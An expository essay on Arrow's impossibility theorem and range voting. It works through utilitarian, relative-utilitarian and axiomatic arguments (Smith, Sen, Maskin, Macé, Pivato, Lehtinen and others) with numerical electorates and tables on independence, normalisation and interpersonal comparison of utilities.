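*Arrow's "impossibility" theorem*, a page of the Center for Range Voting, gives a short proof for methods that become a majority vote when only two candidates stand. Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. If A wins, removing B lets C beat A by two votes to one. If B wins, removing C lets A beat B by the same margin, and if C wins, removing A lets B beat C. So whoever wins, removing one of the losers changes the result. Arrow's full theorem also covers methods that don't reduce to a majority vote.

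Weakening the conditions slightly doesn't help much. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that all of them can hold together if collective indifference need not be transitive, so that society may be indifferent between A and B and between B and C but still prefer A to C. Allan Gibbard then proved that every procedure of this kind gives power to an oligarchy, a group that decides whenever its members agree and whose members each have a veto. The political scientist William Riker concluded that government by the will of the people is incoherent, but advocates of range voting attribute the problem to the ranked ballot.

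### What rankings leave out

Arrow knew that preferences vary in strength, but he left this out of his theorem because he thought society could do nothing with the information. He regarded a person's utility as "a psychic magnitude in his mind" and saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. He thought that even a perfect measure of how much each voter cared would not determine how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference.

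Smith answers with an example of two small electorates, each with two voters. The numbers are utilities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First electorate, voter 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| First electorate, voter 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Sum** | 0 | **4** | 3 |
| Second electorate, voter 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Second electorate, voter 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Sum** | 0 | 3 | **4** |

Suppose that in two electorates, voter 1 ranks the candidates C, B, A and voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, but the utilitarian winner is B in the first electorate and C in the second. A method that uses only rankings receives identical ballots from both, so it must return identical results. If it treats voters alike and candidates alike, it must declare B and C tied. Score ballots preserve the difference, even when both voters normalise their scores. On a 0–10 scale, B beats C by 15 to 13.3 in the first electorate, and C beats B by the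 same margin in the second.

Smith concludes that independence, as Arrow worded it, is harmful because it forces society to order B and C the same way in both cases. He proposes a version in which society must order two candidates the same way in two elections if every voter's *utilities* for them are the same in both. Adding up raw utilities satisfies this version and Arrow's other conditions, so no impossibility theorem follows.

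Two other objections to Arrow are weaker. Smith complains that Arrow demanded a full ranking when an election needs only a winner, but he concedes that Gibbard's later version of the theorem, which requires only a set of winners, largely removes this objection. Hillinger argues that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to voting at all, because every voting method except the unanimity rule turns ballots into numbers and does arithmetic with them. But the theorem restricts the information that enters a procedure and allows any calculation after that. It applies to the Borda count, for example, because the numbers that the Borda count adds up come from rankings.

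### Strength of preference without comparison

A score ballot adds to a ranking the relative sizes of a voter's own preferences and a scale that all voters share. Range voting needs the shared scale to escape Arrow's theorem, because Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains if utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people.

Smith's two electorates show why. If comparisons are meaningless, each voter's zero and unit are arbitrary, so doubling one voter's utilities or adding a constant to them should not change the result, even if the other voter's numbers stay the same. In the first electorate, doubling voter 1's utilities and subtracting 1 changes the values of B and C from 1 and 2 to 1 and 3. Halving voter 2's utilities and adding 0.5 changes that voter's values of B and C from 3 and 1 to 2 and 1. These are the utilities for B and C in the second electorate. The rescaling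 also changes the values of A, but the utility version of independence makes A irrelevant to the choice between B and C. Society must therefore order B and C the same way in both electorates. Since such rescaling can turn any voter's utilities for two candidates into any other pair of numbers in the same order, only the order can matter, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

Hillinger quotes a later survey by Sen in support of the cardinal approach. In the quoted passage, Sen says that utilitarianism comfortably meets conditions that no ranking rule can meet, but only in a "cardinal interpersonally comparable framework".

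A shared scale is enough to escape Arrow's theorem, without cardinal information. If "good" means the same to every voter, a method can compare candidates by their median or worst grade without assuming that the step from fair to good equals the step from good to very good. Majority judgment, which compares median grades, therefore escapes the theorem just as range voting does. Since escaping the theorem doesn't justify summing scores, utilitarians need further assumptions to do so.

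In the 1970s economists worked out how much information beyond individual rankings is needed to escape Arrow's theorem. They defined each assumption about the comparability of people's utilities by which changes to the utility numbers must leave the collective ranking unchanged.

| Assumption about utilities | Changes that must not matter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only each person's order has meaning | Any order-preserving change, separately for each person | Arrow's impossibility |
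| Cardinal, but not comparable | A multiplier and a constant for each person | The impossibility remains (Sen) |
| Levels are comparable, differences are not | One order-preserving change for everybody | Ranking by the worst-off is possible |
| Differences are comparable, levels are not | One multiplier for everybody, a constant for each person | The sum (d'Aspremont and Gevers) |
| Levels and differences are comparable | One multiplier and one constant for everybody | The sum, given further conditions (Maskin) |

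Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers published their result in 1977. Besides comparable differences, they assumed an unrestricted domain, the utility version of independence, a Pareto principle and anonymity, which means that it doesn't matter who has which utility. A case with two people shows why these assumptions lead to the sum. Suppose one outcome gives Ann 6 and Bob 2, written (6, 2), and another gives (3, 5). By anonymity (6, 2) is exactly as good as (2, 6), so we can compare (2, 6) with (3, 5) instead. Subtracting 2 from Ann's utility and 5 from Bob's in both outcomes leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). This doesn't affect the comparison, because each person's constant is arbitrary. The new outcomes differ only in who has the 1, so they are equally good, and therefore (6, 2) and (3, 5) are too. The same argument shows that any two outcomes with the same sum are equally good, and by the Pareto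 principle a larger sum is better. With more people, the proof repeats the same two steps of swapping utilities and subtracting constants.

Egalitarians would object to the assumption about levels. If each person's constant is arbitrary, "Ann is worse off than Bob" has no meaning, so nobody can give priority to the worse off. Eric Maskin answered this objection in 1978 with a theorem that also allows comparisons of levels. He had to add two conditions to derive the sum of utilities. Separability means that people who are indifferent between two outcomes have no effect on the choice between them. Continuity means that tiny changes in utility cannot cause abrupt changes in the collective ranking.

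Maskin's conditions also rule out the prioritarian method of adding square roots. The utilities (0, 4) and (1, 1) tie under this method, since the square roots of each total 2. Adding 5 to everybody's utility gives (5, 9), whose square roots total about 5.24, and (6, 6), whose square roots total about 4.90, which breaks the tie. A prioritarian can answer that well-being has a real zero, the point at which a life is no longer good for the person living it. If so, adding 5 to everybody's utility describes happier people, and the ranking need not stay the same.

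The rules of range voting treat scores as comparable across voters. Every voter uses the same scale, and a 7 on one ballot counts the same as a 7 on any other. The mathematics requires only this, whether or not equal scores represent equal utilities.

### When a losing candidate withdraws

Once ballots are filled in, range voting satisfies the score version of independence, because B's total doesn't depend on anyone's score for C. If officials strike C from the ballots in the 55/45 election, B still beats A by 845 to 550.

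But suppose C withdraws before the vote and the voters normalise their scores again. With two candidates left, everyone gives 10 to the one they prefer and 0 to the other.

| Voters | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **550** | 450 |

The winner changes from B to A because the last-place candidate has left the race. No voter's utilities have changed, and nobody has voted dishonestly.

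Arrow illustrated independence with a candidate who dies after the polls close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is an odd illustration, because his condition concerns what happens when preferences change, and a death need not change anyone's preferences among the survivors. The example fits range voting very well, though, because B takes office if C dies the day after the election, whereas A does if C dies the week before.

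Range voting with normalised scores becomes a majority vote when only two candidates stand, so the short proof given earlier applies to it. Whenever three candidates form a majority cycle, one of the losers could change the winner by withdrawing.

The Center for Range Voting's page on Arrow argues that a voter's scores for A, B and C are "totally independent scoring decisions", so range voting does what Arrow thought impossible. The scores are independent once the ballot is cast, but not while a voter is choosing them if that voter normalises, scaling the scores to fit the candidates running. In its "fine print" the page concedes that range voting fails independence under some precise wordings. It says the method that passes them is "honest utility voting", the raw-utility method that Smith rejected for real elections.

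Normalising ballots during the count doesn't secure independence either. Macé (2015), in *Voting with Evaluations*, examines a rule based on the "relative utilitarianism" of Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, which normalises every ballot before adding the scores. The value of a voter's score for B then depends on that voter's scores for the other candidates, so the rule violates independence. Macé thinks normalising is reasonable for utilities that have no common scale, but not obviously appropriate for ballots, where voters already share one. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Voting* proposes a system that equalises all voters' inputs and is said to satisfy Arrow's conditions. If the equalising depends on which candidates are standing, this system will violate independence too.

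A utilitarian can accept some of this. In a race between A and B alone, normalised ballots cannot show that the 55 hardly mind which of them wins. When C also stands, the 55 can score B relative to C, and the candidate with the greater sum wins. On this view C is relevant, and the two-candidate election gives the wrong result. But whoever controls the list of candidates gains influence over the result. In the example, an official who wants A to win only has to keep C off the ballot. If scores were fixed, removing C would not help A. Computer scientists study this as electoral control, and *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) includes normalised range voting among the seven systems it analyses.

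Voters could avoid the problem by treating the scale as absolute. Someone who scores B at 8 because B would make a good mayor has no reason to change that score when C withdraws. But this would take unusual restraint from the 55, who would lose to a minority because they gave A only a 2-point advantage over B in a two-candidate race when the ballot allows 10.

STAR voting fails independence even with fixed scores. In the original 55/45 election the finalists are B and A, and A wins the runoff. If A's 55 supporters raise C from 0 to 2 and change nothing else, C's total rises to 560, ten points more than A's. The finalists are then B and C, and B wins by 55 to 45. Approval voting and majority judgment satisfy independence once ballots are completed, because each candidate's total or median depends only on that candidate's own marks.

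Arrow himself came to think well of scoring. According to *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem*, he agreed in the Center for Election Science's *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*, recorded in October 2012, that his theorem doesn't apply to methods like range voting. He also said that scoring with three or four levels was probably "the best" way to elect a single winner. The first remark follows from how he set up the theorem, and no careful critic disputes it. The second is more interesting because he had once dismissed adding utilities, but it is a tentative opinion about a coarse scale, much closer to Hillinger's three scores than to Smith's continuous range.

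### Axioms that lead to adding

Arrow's method can also show that exactly one rule meets a list of conditions, rather than none. *Formal utilitarianism and range voting* (Pivato, 2014) derives range voting from six axioms. Anonymity requires a rule to treat voters equally, and neutrality requires it to treat candidates equally. The other four axioms are reinforcement, overwhelming majority, maximal expressiveness and the absence of minority overrides.

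Reinforcement is the axiom that leads to adding. If two separate groups of voters would each elect the same candidate, the two groups together must elect that candidate as well. Any method that adds up points satisfies it, because a candidate who leads in both halves of the electorate must lead in the whole. Instant-runoff voting does not satisfy it, as Smith shows with two districts:

| Ranking | District 1 | District 2 |
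|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 70 | |
| B, A, C, D | 60 | |
| C, B, A, D | 53 | |
| D, C, B, A | 9 | |
| A, D, C, B | | 8 |
| D, B, A, C | | 5 |

In district 1, D is eliminated first and then B. B's 60 votes pass to A, who beats C by 130 to 62. In district 2, A has an outright majority. When officials count the districts together, D is again eliminated first, but five of D's 14 votes now go to B, which lifts B above C. C is eliminated next, all 62 of C's votes pass to B, and B beats A by 127 to 78, even though A would have won each district separately.

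Condorcet methods violate reinforcement too. Suppose six voters form a perfect cycle, with two ranking ABC, two BCA and two CAB. The three candidates are in the same position, so a neutral method must declare a three-way tie. Now suppose three more voters join, two ranking BAC and one ABC, so that B wins among these three. Reinforcement in its usual form also covers ties, so if one group has B among its tied winners and the other elects B alone, B must win overall. But among all nine voters A beats both B and C by 5 to 4, so every Condorcet method must elect A.

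A Condorcet supporter won't see this as a problem. Four of the six voters in the cycle prefer A to B, and someone who believes in majority rule sees no reason to ignore that preference just because the group had no clear winner. The example shows that anyone who accepts reinforcement must give up always electing the Condorcet winner.

Macé keeps the electorate fixed and replaces reinforcement with separability, which requires that if a voter gives two candidates the same score, the level of that score must not affect which of the two wins. A strong Pareto axiom requires a candidate to rank above a rival if no voter scores the candidate lower than the rival and at least one scores the candidate higher. Macé proves that with at least three voters and scores anywhere from 0 to 1, a rule for comparing candidates that satisfies these two axioms, anonymity and continuity must assign a value to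 each score and elect the candidate with the greatest total value.

Majority judgment fails separability. Take three voters and two candidates, X and Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Good | Very good |
| Voter 2 | Poor | Very poor |
| Voter 3 | Excellent | Excellent |

X's median grade is good and Y's is very good, so Y wins. If voter 3 instead thinks both candidates should be rejected, X's median falls to poor and Y's to very poor, so X wins. Voter 3 is indifferent between the candidates in both cases, yet changing their grades changes the winner. Defenders of majority judgment can accept this as a drawback of using medians, because a few exaggerated grades usually move a median less than a total. They would reject separability on practical grounds, because voters may be strategic. Macé's proof sets that concern aside by assuming sincere ballots.

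Separability is slightly weaker than reinforcement. On a scale with only a few grades, it doesn't always guarantee that a rule works by adding up values assigned to the grades. Macé describes a rule for two voters and four grades that satisfies separability, anonymity and strong Pareto, but no assignment of values to the grades can reproduce it.

### What to add

Macé's four axioms leave open how much each score should count. A method could add the scores themselves, their squares or their square roots. Suppose two voters both give candidate A a score of *m*, one of them gives candidate B 0 and the other gives B 10, and everybody else is indifferent between A and B. The rule in use can be identified from the *m* at which A and B tie. If the rule adds scores, *m* is 5. If it adds square roots, *m* is 2.5, because a step near the bottom of the scale counts for more. If it adds squares, *m*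 is about 7.1.

Two further axioms fix *m* at 5 and lead to range voting. Symmetry invariance requires tied candidates to stay tied when every voter reverses the scale, so that a 10 becomes a 0 and a 7 becomes a 3. Contraction invariance requires them to stay tied when all voters shrink all their scores by the same proportion.

By the definition of *m*, the scores (*m*, *m*) tie with (0, 10). Reversing the scale shows that (10 − *m*, 10 − *m*) ties with (10, 0). The order of the voters doesn't matter, so *m* and 10 − *m* must be equal, and *m* is 5. Halving all the scores in the tie between (5, 5) and (0, 10) shows that (2.5, 2.5) ties with (0, 5), so 2.5 lies halfway in value between 0 and 5. Reversing the scale again shows that 7.5 lies halfway between 5 and 10. Repeating these steps establishes the proper value of every score that can be reached by halving, and continuity extends the result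 to all other scores.

Square roots pass the contraction test, so symmetry is the axiom that excludes them. Symmetry treats a vote of 7 for a candidate as a vote of 3 against, which makes the top and bottom of the scale mirror images. A prioritarian should reject this axiom, because they think lifting one voter from 0 to 1 matters more than lifting another from 9 to 10.

For ballots with a finite number of grades, Macé replaces most of these axioms with one called compensation. If one voter raises a candidate by one grade and another lowers the same candidate by one grade, the candidate's position must stay the same. Compensation and the strong Pareto axiom together imply that the method adds equally spaced scores. But compensation comes very close to assuming this conclusion, since it means that every step on every ballot has the same worth.

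Macé points out that Pivato's theorem characterises range voting only up to an equivalence between rules, and that in Macé's framework the equivalent rules include every method that adds some value for each score. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which values to add. None of these theorems can determine whether voters' scores report utility or welfare.

### How much a ballot should let voters say

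Plurality, the Borda count and approval voting also add points and satisfy reinforcement, as range voting does, so Pivato needs his remaining axioms to choose among additive methods. The Center for Range Voting explains those axioms in *Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting*.

The overwhelming majority axiom requires that if copies of one group of voters keep joining the electorate, that group's choice must eventually win, and other voters can only break ties in the group's result. This excludes methods under which one kind of ballot could outweigh any number of others. A method allows minority overrides if a single voter can always change the result. Adding unlimited utilities allows them, since a voter can always write a larger number. Forbidding overrides therefore gives the scale a maximum and a minimum.

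Requiring maximal expressiveness then leaves only range voting. One method is at least as expressive as another if it accepts all the other's ballots and gives the same result when voters use only those. Range voting accepts plurality and approval ballots as scores of 0 and 1 and, with three candidates, Borda ballots as scores of 1, ½ and 0. In each case it elects the same winner as the other method.

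A supporter of approval voting can accept every other axiom and reject the one on expressiveness. That axiom measures expressiveness by the number of different ballots a voter may cast, regardless of how well voters can use them. Additional scores are valuable only if they carry information. A scale from 0 to 99 is much more expressive than Hillinger's three scores, but that is no gain if voters know too little to use it.

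Smith tried to justify the full scale by how voters would use it. His uniqueness theorem covers methods in which each voter chooses a list of numbers, one per candidate, from a fixed set of permitted lists, and the candidate with the highest total wins. The set must treat all candidates alike, and the numbers must be bounded. In a large electorate with opinion polls, a tie between one particular pair of candidates is usually far more likely than any other tie. A rational voter therefore first makes the gap between those two as wide as the rules allow. Smith asks whether the ballot still lets the voter express anything about the other candidates.

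Under plurality, a voter who names one of the two frontrunners can't express an opinion of the other candidates. In a three-candidate Borda election, a voter who gives 2 points to one frontrunner and none to the other must give the third candidate exactly 1 point, whatever the voter thinks of them. Under range voting, a voter who gives the frontrunners +1 and −1 can still give the third candidate any score in between.

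The contrast can also be shown geometrically. Raising or lowering all three scores by the same amount cannot affect the winner, so ballots that differ only in this way can be treated as the same. The permitted range ballots then fill a regular hexagon, and the six Borda ballots are the corners of another hexagon, turned by 30 degrees. The range ballots that give a voter's preferred frontrunner the widest lead over the other form an edge of the first hexagon, so the voter can still give the third candidate any permitted score. Only one Borda ballot, at a corner of the second hexagon, gives the widest lead, and it ranks the third candidate between the frontrunners.

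Smith's main requirement is that rational voters always remain free to give continuously variable information about roughly N/2 separate pairs of candidates in an N-candidate election. To rule out a few odd-shaped sets of ballots, he also requires at least one of three conditions: the set of ballots is as large as possible for a given maximum difference between two candidates' scores; the set has no gaps or dents and a voter can always rationally give a favourite the top score; or honest normalised voting is possible on the full scale. These requirements leave range voting as the only method.

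Smith narrows the field considerably before he states any axioms, by considering only additive methods. This excludes instant-runoff voting, Condorcet methods, majority judgment and STAR, whose supporters have no reason to accept the restriction. Among additive methods, the demand for continuous information eliminates approval voting, which lets a voter mark each candidate up or down but nothing in between. Smith's analysis of rational voters weakens the case for that demand. In his standard case, where polls leave every candidate's total equally uncertain, a voter deals with the most likely tie, then the next most likely, and ends up giving every candidate either +1 or −1, which is an approval ballot. The intermediate scores that set range voting apart are useful to honest voters, but Gibbard's theorem on strategic voting, which Smith discusses alongside Arrow's, gives little reason to expect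 all voters to be honest.

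## Whether one voter's scores can be compared with another's

Range voting counts a 7 the same on every ballot, but the utilitarian argument for it requires those 7s to stand for roughly equal amounts of good. Some critics deny that "this helps Ann more than it hurts Bob" means anything. Others think it is meaningful but that nobody can measure the amounts. A critic can also accept that the amounts are meaningful and measurable, and object only that scores from 0 to 10 can't express them.

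### Robbins's objection

The best-known doubts about measurement come from Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, who argued in 1932 that comparisons of satisfaction have no place in economic science. One of his targets was a popular argument for redistribution, that moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one should raise total utility because an extra pound means less to someone who already has many. Robbins replied that the rich person might get more satisfaction from money than the poor one does. As Scarantino reports in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, Robbins held that no test could show whether one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. He admitted that people make such comparisons every day, but they make them differently in different times and places, which he took as evidence that the comparisons rest on convention.

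Utilitarians had similar doubts long before. Bentham once wrote that one might "as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears", in a passage used as an epigraph in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009). William Stanley Jevons stated the problem more exactly in 1871. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) quotes him as saying that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible to feeling as another, and that nobody could ever discover this if the ratio were the same "in all directions". Choices between gambles cannot reveal this difference either, since they leave each person's unit of utility arbitrary.

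Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes a 1938 comment in which Robbins described his politics as "provisional utilitarianism". He wanted economists to go on making comparisons but to state the assumption behind them: if people have equal capacity for satisfaction, then a given policy raises total welfare. He thought the justification for that assumption was more ethical than scientific. Many economists nevertheless drew a stronger conclusion than his, that they should avoid comparisons altogether.

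Scarantino also describes the replies of Robbins's contemporaries. Roy Harrod thought it slightly ridiculous for economists to be so strict on this point when so much else in their subject was conjecture. Terence Hutchison proposed defining the comparison by people's observable reactions to stimuli, which would make it testable. More recently, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* proposes the smallest increase a person can notice as a possible common unit.

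Both tests would produce numbers, but someone must still decide that equal reactions, or equal counts of noticeable steps, are equally good. If we count steps, a voter who can tell forty grades of politician apart would count for more than one who can tell four, and it is not obvious why she should. Robbins was right that measurement alone cannot supply this judgment, but that doesn't make the judgment meaningless. Almost everyone agrees that a person who loses her home loses more than a neighbour whose view gets slightly worse, and a utilitarian can use rough comparisons like this even with no way to make them exact.

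### Judging results and counting ballots

Some voting theorists apply the objection specifically to range voting. In a poll of specialists, Dan Felsenthal said that range voting implies that comparisons between people "are possible and acceptable—which they are not!" Mathias Risse argued that such comparisons become more problematic as a voting method collects finer information about preferences.

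Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, replies that both confuse ballots with utilities. A voter filling in a score ballot compares candidates, not voters, and the officials only add up the scores. Comparisons between voters arise when somebody asks whether the winner was the best candidate. The answer depends on the voters' underlying utilities, which are the same whether they vote by scoring candidates, ranking them or naming one. For the same reason, Lehtinen rejects Clifford Hildreth's 1953 argument that majority rule also compares voters because it weighs the number who gain against the number who lose.

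Lehtinen would therefore judge voting methods using invented electorates. The theorist stipulates every voter's utilities, works out how these people would vote under each method, and checks how often each method elects the utilitarian winner, so nobody has to measure a real person's satisfaction. Lehtinen adds that theorists who rely on rankings are no better off, because voters can misreport their rankings too, so a real election doesn't reveal the true rankings either.

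This is a good defence of using total utility as a standard, as Smith's simulations do, but it is less convincing on how to set that standard. Lehtinen holds that a way of comparing voters' utilities favours no voting method so long as every method is judged by the same one. But if the theorist gives every imaginary voter utilities that run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, honest range voting elects the utilitarian winner every time, by construction. If some voters have wider ranges than others, it will sometimes elect someone else. Lehtinen reports that changing the comparisons has made no real difference to the results so far, but those studies covered the Borda count, parliamentary agendas, and approval and plurality voting, not range voting.

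Lehtinen's defence also does not extend to the score ballot. Lehtinen expects strategic voters to give one candidate the maximum score and the rest zero. If they do, range voting could reveal less about strength of preference than methods whose ballots don't record it.

### What the bounded scale leaves out

Even honest voters cannot fully report on a bounded scale how much an election matters to them. Suppose the 55/45 election matters *k* times as much to each of the 55 voters as to each of the 45. The 55 then have utilities of 10*k* for A, 8*k* for B and 0 for C, while the 45 still have 0, 9 and 10.

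| *k* | Total for A (550*k*) | Total for B (440*k* + 405) | Utilitarian winner | Range-voting winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 845 | B | B |
| 2 | 1,100 | 1,285 | B | B |
| 3.7 | 2,035 | 2,033 | A | B |
| 5 | 2,750 | 2,605 | A | B |
| 10 | 5,500 | 4,805 | A | B |

As before, A has the greater sum of utilities once *k* passes about 3.7. The normalised ballots are the same at every *k*, so B always wins the count.

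The damage in this example is limited because B gives the 55 voters 80% of what they want. At *k* = 10, electing B wastes 695 of a possible 5,500 units, about 13%, and the waste stays below 20% however large *k* becomes. Where a voter's scale starts does no harm, since adding a constant to all of one voter's utilities raises every candidate's total equally, so only the size of the voter's unit matters.

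Closer elections are more fragile. Lehtinen discusses an example with 19 voters, whose normalised utilities are:

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10.8** | 10.4 | 7.5 |

Lehtinen then halves the stakes of the six voters in the first row and doubles those of the three in the second, which makes B the best candidate, by 12.2 to 8.1. B would have the greater sum even if the only change were that the election mattered 12% less to the six than to everybody else, but honest normalised ballots would still elect A.

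Lehtinen limits the problem by requiring that no voter's utility count more than twice as much as another's, since a larger gap would raise the question of why each person has one vote. Under this limit, B would remain the right winner in the 55/45 election, but A might not in the election with 19 voters. The limit is an ethical restriction on which comparisons to make, much like Robbins's assumption that people have equal capacity for satisfaction, and does not measure how strongly voters actually feel.

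*k* might be large for two reasons. The 55 might feel everything more keenly, as in Jevons's example, in which case none of their choices would show it. Or this election might matter more to them relative to the rest of their lives, perhaps because their jobs depend on it. Choices can reveal this second difference. For example, someone could ask each voter how many months' pay she would give up, or what risk to her health she would accept, to change the result. A ballot that lists only the candidates cannot measure either difference.

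### Equal influence as a principle

Relative utilitarianism treats normalisation as the right way to compare people, rather than as an error in range voting. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms, applied to preferences over lotteries. They proved that the only rule satisfying their axioms is to scale each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then add them. Their main change to Arrow's axioms was to let the collective ranking respond when the strength of somebody's preference changes.

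Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler version. A social planner moves one percentage point of probability from Ann's favourite outcome to her least favourite, and must decide how many points to move the other way for Bob to make up for it. Their separability axiom requires this number to depend only on Ann's and Bob's preferences, so the planner can't give Ann extra weight because few other people share her views. An invariance axiom concerns options that everybody considers equivalent to some lottery over the remaining ones. If people change their minds only about which lottery that is, the number must stay the same. Surprisingly, this stops the planner from discounting tastes that seem bad. An anonymity axiom requires the planner to treat people alike. Together with a Pareto principle, these axioms imply that one point for Ann is always worth one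 point for Bob.

*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) derives the same rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's premises. Suppose that only Ann and Bob care which of two lotteries takes place. Moving from the first to the second benefits Ann as much as a 20-percentage-point increase in her chance of getting her best outcome rather than her worst, and it harms Bob by the same amount on his own scale. Under the impartiality axiom, the two lotteries are then equally good. By Harsanyi's theorem, the moral ranking gives Ann some weight *a* and Bob some weight *b*. Since the lotteries are equally good, 0.2*a* − 0.2*b* = 0, so the weights are equal.

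Karni and Weymark acknowledge that the 0-to-1 scale treats people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not", and they cite Robbins for the view that such a postulate is ethical. A true measure of well-being, if somebody found one, would probably disagree with the scale, but using that measure would give more weight to people who happen to have a greater capacity for well-being. On Karni and Weymark's view, the standard does not depend on *k*, so B is the right winner of the 55/45 election however much more the 55 care. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Lehtinen quotes, thought the equal scale was false as a description, since we do not "all reach the same peaks and valleys". A relative utilitarian can agree with him and still use the scale on ethical grounds.

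Normalising ballots, so that every voter uses the full range of scores, is harder to defend when people's circumstances differ. Suppose a port town of 100 voters is electing a mayor, and one of the two candidates would close the fishing harbour. Forty voters would lose their livelihoods, while the other 60 mildly favour closure because the mornings would be quieter. If closure does 1 unit of good for each of the 60 and 50 units of harm to each of the 40, it does 60 units of good and 2,000 of harm in total. On normalised ballots, everyone gives one candidate 10 and the other 0, however much they have at stake, and closure wins by 600 to 400. The difference in stakes doesn't depend on fishermen being more sensitive than their neighbours, since the two groups would change sides if they changed places. Refusing to favour people with a greater capacity for well-being therefore does not justify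 ignoring that difference.

The problem arises because the two candidates on the ballot set the ends of the scale. The theorems about relative utilitarianism assume a much longer list of options. Börgers and Choo's proof requires more than six times as many alternatives as people, and they give the possible income tax codes as an example of such a large set. Karni and Weymark assume that each person has a preference between some pair of lotteries to which everyone else is indifferent, which is impossible when voters outnumber candidates. If the scale ran from the worst to the best of all the policies a town might adopt, the closure might raise a resident's utility by 0.01 and lower a fisherman's by 0.5. The totals would then be 0.6 for closure and 20 against. Relative utilitarianism over this wider range would therefore reject the closure, which wins when scores are normalised over the two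 candidates.

Range voting allows a resident to score the candidates 5 and 5.1, but she would give up nearly all her influence by doing so. A relative utilitarian who accepts the ballot's scale can say that honest range voting always elects the best candidate, because "best" then means having the highest normalised total. But that candidate may do much less good than a rival, and the reason for adding utilities was to find the candidate who would do the most good.

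### When a 6 is not a 6

Voters may also interpret the same scale differently, so that a 6 is faint praise from one person and close to enthusiasm from another. How much this matters depends on how their interpretations differ.

If a generous voter adds two points to every candidate's score, the extra points don't change the result, for the same reason that the zero point of utility doesn't matter. This holds only if she scores every candidate. Where the rule averages scores and allows blanks, a candidate known mainly in a region of generous voters benefits from their generosity.

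A cautious voter who keeps all her scores between 4 and 6 has a fifth of the influence of one who uses the whole scale. Normalisation corrects this by having every voter give her favourite the top score and her least favourite the bottom score, but voters must still judge how to score the candidates in between. In the 55/45 election, all of B's points come from these middle scores. If all 100 voters give 5 to a good candidate who isn't their favourite, B gets 500 points and loses to A, who gets 550, although nobody's utilities have changed and nobody has tried to deceive. Verbal labels such as "great" and "middling" may help voters agree on what the numbers mean. But labels also make voters more likely to judge each candidate on an absolute standard, and a voter who finds all the candidates middling will then leave most of the scale unused.

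### Whether the differences average out

In *Statistical utilitarianism* (2013), Pivato accepts that comparisons between people are imprecise but argues that the imprecision hardly matters in a large population. Abba Lerner had used a related argument about redistribution in 1944 to support a choice for a group despite ignorance about individuals. He argued that if nobody knows which of two people benefits more from money, and each benefits less from every additional pound, dividing the money equally gives the highest *expected* total utility.

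In Pivato's model, voter *i*'s true utility for candidate *a*, in units common to everybody, is *cᵢuᵢ*(*a*). The number *cᵢ* converts the voter's private units into the common ones, and nobody knows its value. The planner sees only a report, *vᵢ*(*a*) = *uᵢ*(*a*) + *εᵢ*(*a*), where *εᵢ* is an error. The voter may have misread the scale or misjudged what the candidate would do. Pivato assumes the following:

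- The conversion factors *cᵢ* are independent of one another, have an expected value of 1, and have a variance of at most *σ*² (the same limit for everyone).
- The errors are independent between voters and independent of the conversion factors. They have an expected value of zero and a variance of at most *τ*².
- For each candidate, the average of the voters' squared utilities *uᵢ*(*a*)² stays below some limit *M*².

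A candidate's average true utility then differs from the average report by the mean of (*cᵢ* − 1)*uᵢ*(*a*) − *εᵢ*(*a*) over all *N* voters. Each of these terms has an expected value of zero, so they tend to cancel, and the variance of their mean is at most (*M*²*σ*² + *τ*²)/*N*. From this Pivato concludes that the candidate with the highest reported total falls more than *δ* short of the best possible average utility with a probability below *p*, provided that

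*N* ≥ 8(*M*²*σ*² + *τ*²) / (*pδ*²).

In Pivato's example, *M* is 5, *σ*² is 1 and *τ*² is 5. With 600,000 voters and utilities that run from −9 to 9, the winner has a 99% chance of being within 0.2 of the optimum. Halving the permitted shortfall requires four times as many voters. Relative utilitarianism with accurate reports requires fewer voters: *N* > 8*σ*²/(*pδ*²).

The effect can be strong even in a small electorate, as the 55/45 election shows. If a coin toss sets each voter's conversion factor at either 1.8 or 0.2, some voters care nine times as much as others. B's expected lead over A in true utility is still 295, with a standard deviation of about 50, so A has almost no chance of overtaking B.

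Now give all 55 A supporters the factor 1.8 and all 45 C supporters 0.2. A's supporters gain 2 × 1.8 × 55 = 198 from having A instead of B, while the others lose only 9 × 0.2 × 45 = 81. A is better by 117, yet the normalised ballots still elect B. The electorate contains nearly the same mixture of strong and weak feelings as before. The difference is that strength of feeling now goes together with political preference. In general,

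average true gap = (average *c*) × (average gap in scores) + covariance of *c* with the gap in scores,

where the gap is B's lead over A on each ballot. The covariance is negative when the voters who care most tend to prefer A. Here the right-hand side is 1.08 × 2.95 − 4.36, or −1.17 per voter. A larger electorate makes the random differences cancel but does nothing to this covariance. With a million voters in the same proportions, B would still win and A would still be better.

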